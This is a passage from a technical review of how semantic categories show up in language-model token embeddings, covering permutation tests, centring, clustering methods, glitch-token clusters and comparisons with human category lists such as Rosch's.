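The real split has the largest gap, so p = 1/35, or about 0.029. This is the smallest p-value possible with eight tokens and this statistic. More shuffles wouldn't lower it, because about 29 of every 1,000 random shuffles would reproduce the real split. With 18 categories, a test this small could never pass Holm's first threshold.

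If we test each category by its own gap, all 70 labellings count separately. The p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, for the months. It is 2/70 for the animals, because labelling the four months "animals" gives a larger gap (0.30) than the real animals do. A comparison list that is itself a tight category can therefore make a real but looser category harder to detect, which is a good reason to draw the comparison words from many different categories.

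The example also leaves out the matching. The months are capitalised and the animals are not, so even the smallest possible p-value would show only that the two groups differ in some way. If each month could swap with only one animal, there would be 2⁴/2 = 8 splits, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/8 = 0.125.

With the months and animals as both targets and attributes, WEAT's effect size for this table is 1.98. If every cosine were ten times closer to 0.30, the two gaps would shrink to 0.03 and 0.015, but the effect size would still be 1.98.

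### What centring changes

If all eight tokens are equally close to the mean direction, the approximate formula, (c − 0.27)/0.73, multiplies every difference between two cosines by 1.37. This doesn't change the order of the 35 splits, so the p-value remains 0.029. The effect size also stays the same, because the gap and σ both grow by that factor.

If some tokens are closer to it than others, we need a more exact formula. Let gᵢ be token i's cosine with the mean direction, and let μ be the length of the mean embedding divided by the length of a token embedding, here 0.52. If all tokens have the same length, the centred cosine is

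(c − μ(gᵢ + gⱼ) + μ²) / √((1 − 2μgᵢ + μ²)(1 − 2μgⱼ + μ²))

The last column below uses this formula with an invented g of 0.45 for the months and 0.60 for the animals.

| | Raw | Centred, equally close to the mean direction | Centred, animals closer to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within months | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Within animals | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Between | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Months' gap | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
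| Animals' gap | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

In the last column, the animals' gap is smaller than it was before centring. Part of their raw similarity came from the direction that all tokens share, which contributed less to the months' similarity.

We must subtract the average over the whole embedding table. If we subtracted the average of these eight tokens instead, the cosines between months and animals would fall to about −0.33, and those within the two categories to about 0.15 and 0.06. The two groups would seem to point in opposite directions only because their common average lies between them.

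Stronger corrections can change the outcome of a test as well as the size of the gap. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, applied whitening, which centres the vectors and then rescales the space so that they vary equally in every direction. They estimated the correction from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text rather than from the test words. Across seven models and ten standard WEAT tests, more than 30% of the results gained or lost significance, and effect sizes moved in both directions. For GPT-2 they used final-layer vectors with an average cosine of 0.997, so the effect on token embeddings is probably smaller. They also didn't separate the effects of centring and rescaling. Still, a category whose significance depends on the correction needs a closer look before anyone draws conclusions.

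### Comparing how tight two categories are

In the example, the months' average similarity is 0.15 higher than the animals'. Ehara shows that testing this difference by shuffling the labels again can mislead. When two tight groups point in different directions, shuffling mixes them into two loose groups. We then measure how much the average similarities of loose, mixed groups differ by chance, rather than how much those of tight groups do.

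Ehara's solution is to reflect one group before shuffling, so that its average direction matches the other's. Each vector x in the first group becomes x − 2(v · x)v, where v is the difference between the two average directions, scaled to length 1. The reflection leaves all the cosines within the group unchanged.

In tests on contextual representations of English words, with a threshold of 0.01, the largest improvement was a drop in false positives from 12 to 8 of 300 word pairs (4.0% to 2.7%). The reflection made little or no difference in most other settings. But it takes almost no computation, so a study that ranks categories by tightness should use it. It isn't needed for the ordinary similarity gap, because the difference in direction is part of what that test should detect.

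### Measures that answer other questions

**Purity at k** is the share of a token's k nearest neighbours that belong to its category, averaged over the category's tokens. For a category of n tokens in a pool of N, the purity expected by chance is (n − 1)/(N − 1). For Gjølbye and colleagues' nouns, that is 63/383, or 16.4%. The best vision model in their main comparison reached 32%, and text encoders reached 71%. A category with four tokens can't score above 30% at k = 10, so k should be at most n − 1. In GPT-2, the pool should contain only one written form of each word.

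The **silhouette score** compares a token's own category with the nearest other one. Let a be the token's average distance from the rest of its category, with distance defined as 1 minus the cosine, and let b be its average distance from the closest other category. The score is

(b − a)/max(a, b)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the token is closer to another category than to its own. In the worked example, " June" has a = 0.38 and b = 0.70, which gives a score of 0.46, while " bird" has a = 0.58 and b = 0.70, which gives 0.17.

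Random vectors score around zero or slightly below when the categories are fixed in advance, but higher when an algorithm finds the clusters in those same vectors. Huang and Wu (2026), in *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona*, trained word2vec on a constructed language with about 130 words and clustered the resulting vectors. The silhouette score was 0.26. Random vectors clustered the same way averaged 0.17, so most of the 0.26 is not evidence of structure in the language.

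The **cosine with the category's centre**, its average unit vector, shows which tokens are typical of the group. Its average over the category is exactly R, so that average adds nothing to W as a measure of the whole group, and because it is higher than W, it makes the group look more tightly clustered. In Huang and Wu's study, the average fell from 0.879 to 0.817 when they removed sentences with foreign names and loanwords. In a category of four words, average pair similarity would fall from 0.70 to 0.56.

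Including a token in its category's centre also raises its cosine with that centre. In a category of four completely unrelated words, each has a cosine of 0.5 with the centre. Huang and Wu counted a word as correctly placed if its cosine with its own category's centre was at least one standard deviation above its average cosine with all 27 centres, and 124 of 125 placements passed. Since the category's centre included the word itself, many unrelated words would pass too. Gjølbye and colleagues avoided this by computing the centres from half of the words and assigning each word in the other half to the nearest centre. On that test, the untrained network got 18% of the nouns right, close to the one in six expected by chance (p = 0.73).

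| Measure | What it tells us about a category | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity gap | Whether its tokens are closer to one another than to comparison tokens, on average | Hides the pattern inside the category |
| Purity at k | Whether its tokens are one another's nearest neighbours | Depends on the size of the category and the pool |
| Silhouette score | Whether it stands apart from the closest other category | Depends on which other categories are in the test |
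| Cosine with the centre | Which tokens are typical, and whether new members would fit | Too high if the centre includes the token itself |

### When the measures disagree

A category can have a clear positive gap even though most of its tokens' nearest neighbours lie outside it. Suppose ten animals have a cosine of 0.35 with one another, and their cosines with 990 other words are normally distributed with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054. The gap is 0.08, an effect of 1.5, and a permutation test would easily detect it if all 45 animal pairs are close to 0.35. But about 7% of the other words, or 69, have a cosine above 0.35 with any given animal. The nine nearest neighbours of " dog" would therefore probably include none of the other nine animals. They might include " leash" and " puppy", while those of " horse" might include " saddle" and " stable". At the same rate, nearly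 3,500 tokens in GPT-2's full vocabulary would be closer to each animal than the other animals are. What the animals have in common is a small part of each embedding, and looking only at nearest neighbours would miss it.

The average can also make two separate clusters look like one category. Suppose the animal words are six mammals and six fish, with a cosine of 0.60 for pairs within each group and 0.30 for pairs across the groups. The cosine between any animal and any comparison word is also 0.30. Of the 66 animal pairs, 30 have a cosine of 0.60 and 36 have 0.30, so the average is 0.44 and the gap is 0.14. The gap would be significant in a permutation test, even though the mammals are no more similar to the fish than to the comparison words. Purity at 5 would be perfect, and the silhouette score for all twelve animals would be 0.19.

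A histogram of the 66 cosines would reveal the problem, because it has two peaks and nothing near the average. Treating the mammals and fish as separate categories raises the silhouette score to 0.43. But if the researcher noticed the two groups only by looking at the cosines, shuffling the labels of the same twelve tokens would not be a fair test of the split, because the split was chosen to fit those cosines.

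## What clustering the whole vocabulary finds

The tests so far start with a category, such as months, and measure whether its tokens are close. A clustering algorithm instead groups all the tokens in the vocabulary by their embeddings, and a researcher then looks for what the members of each group have in common. This can turn up groups that nobody would have thought to list, such as time zones. But because the groups are fitted to the embeddings, the same embeddings can't serve as independent evidence for any of them, which was also the problem with the split between mammals and fish.

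### How k-means forms groups

K-means divides the embeddings into k groups in four steps:

1. Choose k starting points as the first centres.
2. Assign each token to the centre nearest to its embedding.
3. Move each centre to the average of its tokens' embeddings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no token changes groups.

The result depends on the starting centres, so researchers usually run the algorithm several times and keep the tightest grouping. In *Denoising Hierarchical Representations*, Ollu and Komodakis (2026) did this with ten sets of starting centres when they clustered token embeddings for a text generator.

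Ordinary k-means uses straight-line distance, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. In GPT-2, length is related to frequency, so k-means may separate common tokens from rare ones because of length alone. Scaling every embedding to length 1 before clustering removes this effect. The squared distance between two scaled vectors is 2 − 2cos, so the closest pairs are those with the highest cosine similarity. Centring doesn't affect ordinary k-means, because subtracting the same vector from every embedding leaves all the distances unchanged, but it does matter if the embeddings are scaled afterwards.

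A variant called spherical k-means works with cosines directly. *FlashHead* (2026) uses it to speed up next-token scoring in Llama-3.2, dividing 128,256 tokens into 8,016 clusters of exactly 16. Equal sizes make the computation efficient, but they don't suit semantic categories. The names of the twelve months would have to share a cluster with four other tokens, and a category of 20 tokens would have to be split.

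### How community detection forms groups

Community detection builds a graph from the embeddings by linking each token to its nearest neighbours, then looks for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to the rest. Khatir and colleagues used this method on the input embeddings of ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT), T5 (a model that generates one text from another) and Llama-3, and on GloVe's word vectors. Llama-3 is the most like GPT-2 of the four because it is the only decoder-only model.

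They gave the link from token i to its neighbour j the weight

exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between the tokens and ρᵢ is the distance from token i to its nearest neighbour. The program adjusts σᵢ until the token's weights add up to log₂ of the number of neighbours, which is 2.58 for six neighbours. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. This makes crowded and sparse regions of the embedding table comparable, but it also gives a token with no closely related tokens a strong link to whichever token is nearest.

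The next step looks for the division with the highest modularity, which compares the links inside each community with the number expected if the links were random:

Q = Σ [L/m − (K/2m)²], summed over all communities

L is the total weight of the links inside a community, K is the sum of all link weights at its tokens, and m is the total weight of all links in the graph. Suppose " dog", " cat" and " horse" are all linked to one another, as are " June", " July" and " March", and one more link joins " horse" to " March". If all seven links have a weight of 1, putting the animals in one community and the months in another gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36. Putting all six tokens in one community gives 0, and putting each in its own gives −0.17.

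Trying every possible division would take far too long, so Khatir and colleagues used the Louvain method. It starts with each token in its own community and moves one token at a time into the neighbouring community that raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it treats each community as a single node and repeats the process. They stopped after one or two rounds of merging, because later rounds increasingly favour joining small communities regardless of how close their embeddings are. To get finer groups, they built new graphs inside each community with fewer neighbours per token.

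### Few large groups or many small ones

Neither method discovers how many groups a vocabulary "really" has. In k-means the researcher chooses the number directly. In community detection it follows from the number of neighbours, as Khatir and colleagues' counts show:

| Model | Tokens | 100 neighbours | 75 | 50 | 25 | 12 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 30,000 | 8 | 133 | 1,058 | 4,442 | 7,718 | 8,626 |
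| T5 | 32,000 | 1 | 115 | 1,203 | 4,551 | 8,137 | 9,407 |
| GloVe (subset) | 25,869 | 9 | 207 | 1,157 | 3,521 | 6,237 | 7,200 |
| Llama-3 | 128,256 | 7 | 23 | 844 | 6,044 | 18,644 | 32,535 |

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give examples of how the contents of clusters change with the number of clusters. They ran k-means on the output embedding table of OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and used the clusters to measure how specialised those subnetworks were. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the average cluster shrinks from about 5,000 tokens to about ten as the number of clusters rises from ten to 5,000.

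| Number of clusters | Their label for one cluster | Some of its tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Subword stems | analys, synth, correl, walked, argued |
| 50 | Three-digit numbers | 199, 128, 255, 999 |
| 100 | Fragments in capitals | ER, IN, CON, AND |
| 1,000 | Economic terminology | economic, capitalism, capital, recession |
| 5,000 | Bees | bee, bees, Honey, hone, Bee |

In the examples Herbst and colleagues give, clusterings with up to 100 clusters group tokens by written form, and topics appear only with 1,000 or more. They had expected a small number of clusters to capture broad topics such as biology. The evidence is thin because they show only one or two clusters at most settings, but Ollu and Komodakis found much the same with 16 clusters, which separated punctuation, word endings, function words and concrete nouns.

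At the other extreme, where communities are smallest, tokens again group mainly by spelling. The five tokens listed for "Bees" are forms or pieces of two words. In T5, Khatir and colleagues found 4,328 words that had several tokens differing only in capitalisation. With six neighbours, 80% of these tokens were in the same community as their counterparts, although the average community had only three or four members. Many of the smallest communities must therefore consist largely of one word in different forms. Groups that resemble semantic categories are easiest to find between these extremes, so a researcher who tries several settings and reports the most convincing one has made another choice that favours finding such groups.

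### Why tight clusters prove little

K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between the tokens and their centres. For n embeddings of length 1, the total within one cluster is

(n − 1)(1 − W)

where W is the within-category similarity from the last section. In the worked example, the months had W = 0.60 and the animals 0.45, which gives 3 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.55 = 2.85. If " March" and " horse" change places, the total rises to 3.44, so k-means prefers the original groups. In other words, it searches for groups with a high W. Finding that W is higher inside its clusters than between random pairs only confirms that the algorithm worked.

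Pure noise can produce impressive numbers this way. If we draw 50,257 random directions in 768 dimensions and find the ten nearest neighbours of one of them, their cosines with it will average about 0.14, nearly four standard deviations above the average for random pairs. A permutation test comparing these ten with other vectors would give a tiny p-value, because we selected them for being close.

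The best remedy is to judge the clusters by labels from another source that existed before the clustering, such as a list of first names or people's ratings of words. Khatir and colleagues, by contrast, took their labels from the clusters when they studied a community of 903 ALBERT tokens about social institutions. They asked GPT-4 to name the theme of each smaller group in the community, then had GPT-4 and a human annotator sort the words into classes based on those names. The result was 82% agreement for "Religious (Christianity)" and 84% for "Military and Law Enforcement". This shows that the groups have recognisable themes, but it is not an independent test of the clusters.

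To test whether a label is more common in a cluster than chance would explain, we can compare the cluster with random groups of the same size. If a cluster has 300 tokens and 240 are first names, we can draw 300 tokens at random many times and count the first names in each draw. The comparison has to use labels rather than cosine similarities, because clustering groups similar tokens together and so gives clusters higher cosine similarities than random groups.

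Two other remedies test whether the vectors contain more structure than noise would:

- **Held-out dimensions.** Cluster the tokens using half of the 768 columns, then measure the cosines in the other half. Tokens that came together by chance in the first half should be no closer than other tokens in the second.
- **Shuffled vectors.** Shuffle each column separately, so that every column keeps its values but no token keeps its combination of them. Then run the same algorithm and compare how tight the clusters are. Huang and Wu's comparison with random vectors was of this kind.

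Neither test separates meaning from spelling, grammar or frequency, because all of these affect many columns at once. Clusters that pass both tests still need outside labels and a matched baseline before anyone calls them semantic.

### Two hundred clusters in RoBERTa

Grindrod and Grindrod read through and described the 200 k-means clusters of RoBERTa's token embeddings in the first half of their study, before using outside labels in the second. The largest cluster had 1,524 tokens and the smallest had one. They set aside 74 clusters that held only symbols and word parts or were devoted to a few specific words. Of the remaining 126, they listed 67 as the clearer examples of groups united by meaning.

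The list includes animals, body parts, countries, sports teams, family relations and time zones. Some of its entries are only loosely semantic. One cluster contains "The", "And" and "But", and another contains comparative adjectives such as " smaller" and " stronger". The cluster labelled "Colours and flavours" (" orange", " chocolate", " wooden", " purple" and " tomato") could also be a group of words that often come before a noun. This cluster fits the earlier expectation that the embedding of " orange" would have something in common with both fruits and colours.

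The list includes clusters for years and time zones but none for months. This isn't evidence that the months are far apart, because the 200 clusters average about 250 tokens each, and the twelve months could easily form a tight group inside a larger cluster that Grindrod and Grindrod described differently or left off the list. Clustering can miss small categories in this way, but a direct test of the similarity gap would not.

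For the second half of the study, they used published ratings of five properties:

- valence, or how pleasant a word is;
- concreteness, or how far it refers to something people can perceive;
- iconicity, or how far its form resembles its meaning, as in "boom";
- how taboo it is;
- the age at which people learn it.

When a word had several tokens, such as "dog" and "Dog", only one of them received the rating, so spelling variants could not inflate the results.

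For each cluster, they counted how many words fell into each band of ratings and calculated how probable those counts would be if the words were a random sample of all the rated tokens. Let pⱼ be the share of all rated words in band j, and Cⱼ the number of the cluster's m rated words in that band. The probability is

m!/(C₁! C₂! …) × p₁^C₁ × p₂^C₂ × …

They then drew 100,000 random sets of the same size and calculated the same probability for each. A cluster counted as sensitive to the property if fewer than 5 in 100,000 random sets would be expected to have a probability as low as the cluster's.

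One cluster contained " horrible", " disgusting", " terrible" and other negative words. Of its 340 rated words, 270 (79%) had a valence below 4, compared with 18% of all rated tokens. The natural logarithm of the probability of getting that many by chance was about −355, far lower than for any of the random sets.

| Property | Rated tokens | Sensitive clusters out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
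| Age of learning | 10,574 | 36 |
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Iconicity | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |

Altogether, 73 clusters were sensitive to at least one property. Chance can't explain this, because 1,000 tests at that threshold should produce about 0.05 false positives. But the effect is concentrated in a minority of clusters. For valence, most clusters had an ordinary mix of pleasant and unpleasant words, so the overall statistical dependence between clusters and ratings was low.

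Grindrod and Grindrod warn that a cluster may be sensitive to a property only because that property is related to another one. The clusters that were sensitive to taboo included a cluster of medical terms and a cluster of negative events. They discount two of the six taboo clusters, which had only one rated word each, and are sceptical about iconicity, which may reflect the number of syllables. The age at which a word is learned is also related to its frequency.

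They argue that grammar and word form alone could not produce such results. This is doubtful for concreteness, since some of their clusters contain only adverbs ending in "-ly". Words like " probably" don't name anything you can touch, so a cluster of adverbs would differ from the rest of the vocabulary in concreteness even if the words were grouped without regard to meaning. The random sets came from all rated words, and sets matched for part of speech and frequency would have been a fairer comparison.

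The valence result is harder to explain away. The negative cluster and another with " incredible", " fantastic" and " amazing" both consist largely of adjectives that fit many of the same sentences, yet RoBERTa's embeddings separate them. The separation isn't consistent, since a cluster of nouns for emotions contains both " sadness" and " excitement". GPT-2 was trained differently and might not make the same distinction.

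### Names, places and numbers in four models

Khatir and colleagues compared their communities with two databases, one of 730,000 first names and 983,000 surnames and the other of countries, states and cities. They report precision, the share of a community's tokens found in the relevant database. The table gives the precision for some of the largest communities in each model, with the number of tokens in brackets.

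| Model | Female first names | Male first names | Places, mostly American |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.87 (552) | 0.85 (946) | 0.72 (267) |
| T5 | 0.89 (162) | 0.94 (209) | 0.84 (159) |
| GloVe | 0.84 (575) | 0.70 (223) | 0.67 (522) |
| Llama-3 | 0.76 (393) | 0.81 (291) | 0.75 (485) |

A random group of several hundred tokens is very unlikely to be three-quarters women's names, so these communities are clearly related to names. It is less clear how well they separate names from other tokens. Khatir and colleagues don't report recall, the share of all the names in the vocabulary that a community contains, because the databases don't match the vocabularies closely enough. Many names could therefore be elsewhere in the vocabulary.

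In ALBERT, smaller communities grouped names by country of origin. One had 55 first names, all confirmed as names, and 71% were common in the German or Swedish group that the researchers assigned to it. Another had 14 surnames, 86% of them Japanese. The selection criteria make these figures look better than they should. Khatir and colleagues kept only the smaller name communities in which at least 70% of the tokens were popular names, so a high precision was partly built in. They also gave each community the country with the highest score and listed only those that scored above 0.5. Any random group of names would also have a best-fitting country, and they don't report how high its score would be.

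Some scores for places, such as the 0.41 for ALBERT's German and French communities, are probably too low because the database lacks some English spellings and handles names of several words poorly. For instance, it lists "Carolina" as a city in Brazil, so the token counted as an error in a community of American places.

The numbers provide better evidence because they already have an order, so nobody has to choose labels for them. In ALBERT, Khatir and colleagues counted a number as correctly ordered if it was among the three nearest neighbours of both the number before it and the number after it. This was true of 89% of the numbers up to 100 and 96% of the years from 1816 to 2021. If the embeddings of 100 numbers were in random order, it would be true of about one in a thousand. The share was lower for larger numbers, such as 71% for those between 300 and 400.

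The reported scores for a single nearest neighbour, which go up to 0.86, can't be right under the published definition. Each number has only one nearest neighbour, but a correctly ordered number must be the nearest neighbour of two others, so at most half the numbers could be correctly ordered. The program may have used a looser rule. The results for three neighbours don't have this problem.

Comparing separately trained models also avoids the circularity, because noise in one model's embeddings won't recur in another's. For 20,603 tokens in the vocabularies of both Llama-3 3B and T5-3B, the two models shared 66% of the three nearest neighbours and 53% of the fifty nearest. Almost none would match by chance. Spelling variants explain some of the overlap, but a word has only about six of them, so they can't explain most of it among the fifty nearest. The rest could reflect grammar, topic or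 kind. Khatir and colleagues also edited some of the clusters to see how the models' behaviour changed, which gives evidence about how the models use the clusters rather than how the embeddings are arranged.

### Replacing the clusters with random groups

Ollu and Komodakis tested whether clusters of token embeddings help another model, a diffusion model that generates text by gradually removing noise from every position instead of writing from left to right. They trained it to recover each token's cluster number along with the token itself. Using 16 clusters improved the generated text on LM1B, a collection of news sentences. A score of the text's unpredictability to GPT-2 Large, where lower is better, fell from 85.2 to 57.3 at the same level of variety, even though the model trained with clusters had trained for fewer steps.

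They then trained a version in which each token belonged to a random cluster. It did no better than the model without clusters, so the improvement didn't come from the extra numbers alone. They conclude that the clusters' meaning matters.

The control supports a weaker conclusion, because random assignment destroys the grouping by grammar, spelling and frequency as well as the grouping by meaning. With 16 clusters, grammar is the most likely source of the improvement, since knowing that the next word is a function word or a noun narrows the choice considerably. The control also didn't match the sizes of the real clusters, which had between 848 and 4,210 tokens, while random assignment gives about 1,900 each. Shuffling the cluster numbers only among words of the same part of speech and similar frequency would show whether meaning contributes anything more.

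They ran this control with BERT's vocabulary. For OpenWebText, they also clustered embeddings of GPT-2's tokens, taken from another diffusion model, LangFlow, rather than from GPT-2. Their generator used units of one or more GPT-2 tokens, so they averaged the embeddings in each unit. The clusters again look mainly grammatical. One contains "the", "of" and "in", another "was", "had" and "said", and another "two", "2" and "three". The silhouette score was 0.057, and they caution that such values are not evidence of well-separated clusters. The boundaries between k-means clusters in an embedding table therefore usually cut through a fairly continuous cloud of vectors rather than marking gaps.

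### Clusters in GPT-2's own table

Research on GPT-2's own embedding table is less systematic. In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins ran k-means on the embedding tables of GPT-2 and GPT-J, a larger open model with the same vocabulary. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they describe the clusters as mostly coherent or semi-coherent in meaning. They judged this by eye, without outside labels or random groups for comparison.

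People can find a theme in many lists, so it helps to check how often they find one in lists made at random. A simple control is to draw a random direction and list the ten tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with it. In GPT-2 large, most of these lists have no clear theme. In perhaps one in five, many of the tokens have something in common, such as being verbs like "runs" or "eats". This estimate is informal, but it suggests that readers aren't just imagining the themes in "mostly coherent" clusters.

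Geometry explains why the lists are usually a jumble. GPT-2 large has 1,280 numbers per embedding, so even the ten closest of its 50,257 tokens should have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a random direction. Their shared component along that direction adds only about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to their cosines with one another. Two tokens from one list, " female" and " alt", had a cosine of 0.06. Most directions in the embedding space therefore don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, unlike the average of the months.

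*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the main patterns in small samples of text. Words at one end of a single pattern shared no clear meaning, but combining patterns gave groups that were easier to interpret. The method sorts words by whether they are positive or negative along each of several patterns, so four patterns can give up to 16 groups and six can give up to 64. The paper also applies this method to GPT-2's embedding table, using four to six patterns.

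Nair and Oh (2026) clustered GPT-2 small's token embeddings with k-means for a study of reading times, *Clozing the Gap*. They compared five runs using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Agreement fell as the number of clusters rose but stayed far above zero. K-means therefore finds much of the same structure whatever the starting centres, although a token near a boundary may change clusters between runs. This stability doesn't show what the clusters are based on, since clusters based on capitals or leading spaces would also recur.

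### Clusters of barely trained tokens

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins describe a kind of cluster unrelated to meaning. To summarise each k-means cluster, they looked for the token nearest to its centre. The same few strings kept appearing, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to.

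In GPT-2 small, many odd tokens, such as " externalToEVA", "quickShip" and various control characters, have embeddings unusually close to the average of the whole table. They are only about 1.53 from that average, while a typical embedding is 3.39 away. Suppose a cluster's centre is 1.5 from the overall average. Its typical member is then √(3.39² − 1.5²), or about 3.0, from the cluster's centre, while an odd token in an unrelated direction is only √(1.53² + 1.5²), or about 2.1, away. The odd token is therefore closer to the centre than the cluster's typical member is. It is also close to many other centres, and k-means assigns it to the nearest one.

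The same tokens distort raw cosine similarities. If the part of an odd token's embedding that is specific to it is perpendicular to the mean direction, the token's cosine with that direction is about 0.80, compared with 0.52 for a typical token. Its cosine with an unrelated typical token would then be about 0.80 × 0.52 = 0.42, well above the usual 0.27. This helps explain why Rumbelow and Watkins found these strings among the nearest neighbours of almost any token they tried. Centring would remove most of this excess similarity.

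However, being near the average isn't a reliable sign of such a token. Some of the embeddings farthest from the average in GPT-2 small belong to strings from web-page code, such as "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity". In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest to the average are common words like " It" and " That", and the odd strings are among the farthest from it, at a distance of about 3.3 compared with a mean of 1.84.

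These tokens share the lack of training described earlier, which Land and Bartolo (2024) trace to building the vocabulary separately from training the model. A token can also become rare when it is merged into a longer one. For example, once "GoldMagikarp" is part of " SolidGoldMagikarp", the tokenizer normally produces the longer token, so the shorter one almost never appears.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the embeddings of such tokens have barely moved from their random starting values. In GPT-2 they have probably moved somewhat, but together, because of the drift of rare tokens described earlier. In GPT-2 small, the twenty or so nearest to the average embedding are all at a distance of 1.530 to 1.537 from it. Rumbelow and Watkins also found that GPT-2 small, given three examples of repeating a string, could repeat 82 of 100 ordinary words but only 18 of 85 odd tokens.

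Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, observed that such tokens tend to cluster in the embedding space and used repeated clustering to search for more of them. Their method did better than three others on eight open models. Land and Bartolo also developed indicators that find barely trained tokens from a model's weights. When Ollu and Komodakis clustered BERT's vocabulary for LM1B, the largest of the 16 clusters was a block of reserved placeholders that never occur in the text.

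A tight cluster can thus form because its tokens had almost no training, and it may still pass tests with held-out dimensions, shuffled vectors and repeated runs. Such clusters may be among the tightest, so anyone clustering GPT-2's embedding table should first count each token in OpenWebText and leave out those that hardly occur.

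## How well embeddings match human category lists

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people which things count as birds or furniture and how good an example each one is. Researchers can use the resulting categories as the outside labels that clusters need, by clustering the same words by their embeddings and checking how well the clusters match. They can also use the ratings for a finer test of whether embeddings reflect that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

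### Three lists from the 1970s

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch made two of the lists. The first, from 1973, has 48 items, six in each of eight categories such as fruit, sports and crimes. The second, from 1975, has 552 items in ten categories, including furniture, vehicles and weapons. Students rated the items in the second list from 1 (a very good example of the category) to 7. They rated robins the best example of a bird and penguins among the worst.

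Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg's 1978 list has 449 items. They asked people how typical each item was of its category and whether it belonged there at all. People agreed about clear cases but disagreed about whether a stroke is a disease, and some changed their minds when asked again later.

Shani and colleagues combined the three lists into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories, but only 943 of the words are different, presumably because some occur more than once. A perfect match with these categories isn't a sensible target, because some items fit their category poorly. For example, Rosch's list of birds includes "bat", which people rated as a very poor example, and an embedding table that groups " bat" with the mammals or with baseball would get a lower score.

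### Adjusted mutual information

To compare clusters with categories, Shani and colleagues mainly used adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information (MI) measures how much a word's cluster reveals about its category:

MI = Σ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ pⱼ))

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of words that are in both cluster i and category j, and pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares in that cluster and that category. Small groups overlap somewhat by luck, so AMI subtracts E, the average MI of random groupings with the same sizes:

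AMI = (MI − E)/(H − E)

H is the average entropy of the two groupings, which is the MI they would have if they matched perfectly.

If the four months and four animals from the earlier example are divided into two clusters of four, there are 70 ways to fill the first cluster. Of these, 2 separate the categories perfectly, 32 put one word from each category in the wrong cluster, and 36 put two words from each category in each cluster. The average MI is E = (2 × 1 + 32 × 0.189 + 36 × 0)/70 = 0.115.

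| Clusters | MI | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Months in one, animals in the other | 1 | 1 |
| One month has changed places with one animal | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Two months and two animals in each | 0 | −0.13 |

With eight words, swapping just two between clusters lowers the score nearly to zero. In a longer list, each mistake lowers it less. If 552 words formed ten equal categories and the errors were spread evenly, an AMI of 0.45 would mean about 28% of the words were in the wrong cluster, and an AMI of 0.55 would mean about 22% were.

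### More than 40 models against the lists

Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 models, including GPT-2 small and medium. For each list, they ran k-means on the items' token embeddings, with as many clusters as the list has categories. They report an average AMI of about 0.45 for the embedding tables and 0.55 at each model's best layer. Word2vec and GloVe scored similarly, so a model doesn't need transformer layers to group words roughly as people do. This fits the idea that the groups come from the statistics of neighbouring words.

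The layers probably add less than the difference between 0.45 and 0.55, because choosing the best of a dozen or more layers gives a higher score even if the layers differ only by chance. But GPT-2's later layers may also contain category information that k-means misses. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions in those layers also dominate straight-line distance, which k-means uses.

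The scores for individual models in the paper's appendix are much lower than these averages. The highest is 0.29, for DeBERTa-large on Rosch's 1975 list. These are some of the others:

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
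| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

If the score of 0.03 for Llama-3.1-70B is right, more than 70% of the words were in the wrong cluster, compared with 90% by chance. The first version of the paper, from 2025, already contained these numbers, so the revised paper may have kept an outdated table. The table also lists negative values of normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so at least one column is mislabelled or wrong. It has no row for GPT-2. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the embeddings match human categories better than chance, without relying on any particular score.

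BERT and similar models, which read text in both directions, often matched the categories better than much larger decoder-only models. To check whether different training texts were responsible, Shani and colleagues compared GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5 models, the only families whose training data they could match. The result was the same, though they acknowledge that other differences remain. Vocabulary is one difference, since the BERT model in the table converts all text to lower case, so "Dog" and "dog" have the same embedding. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa has nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-2 and still scored 0.24 on the 1975 list.

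### Compression

The paper's main argument is that language models compress concepts more than people do. Shani and colleagues give each grouping a cost:

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of the items from their group's centre)

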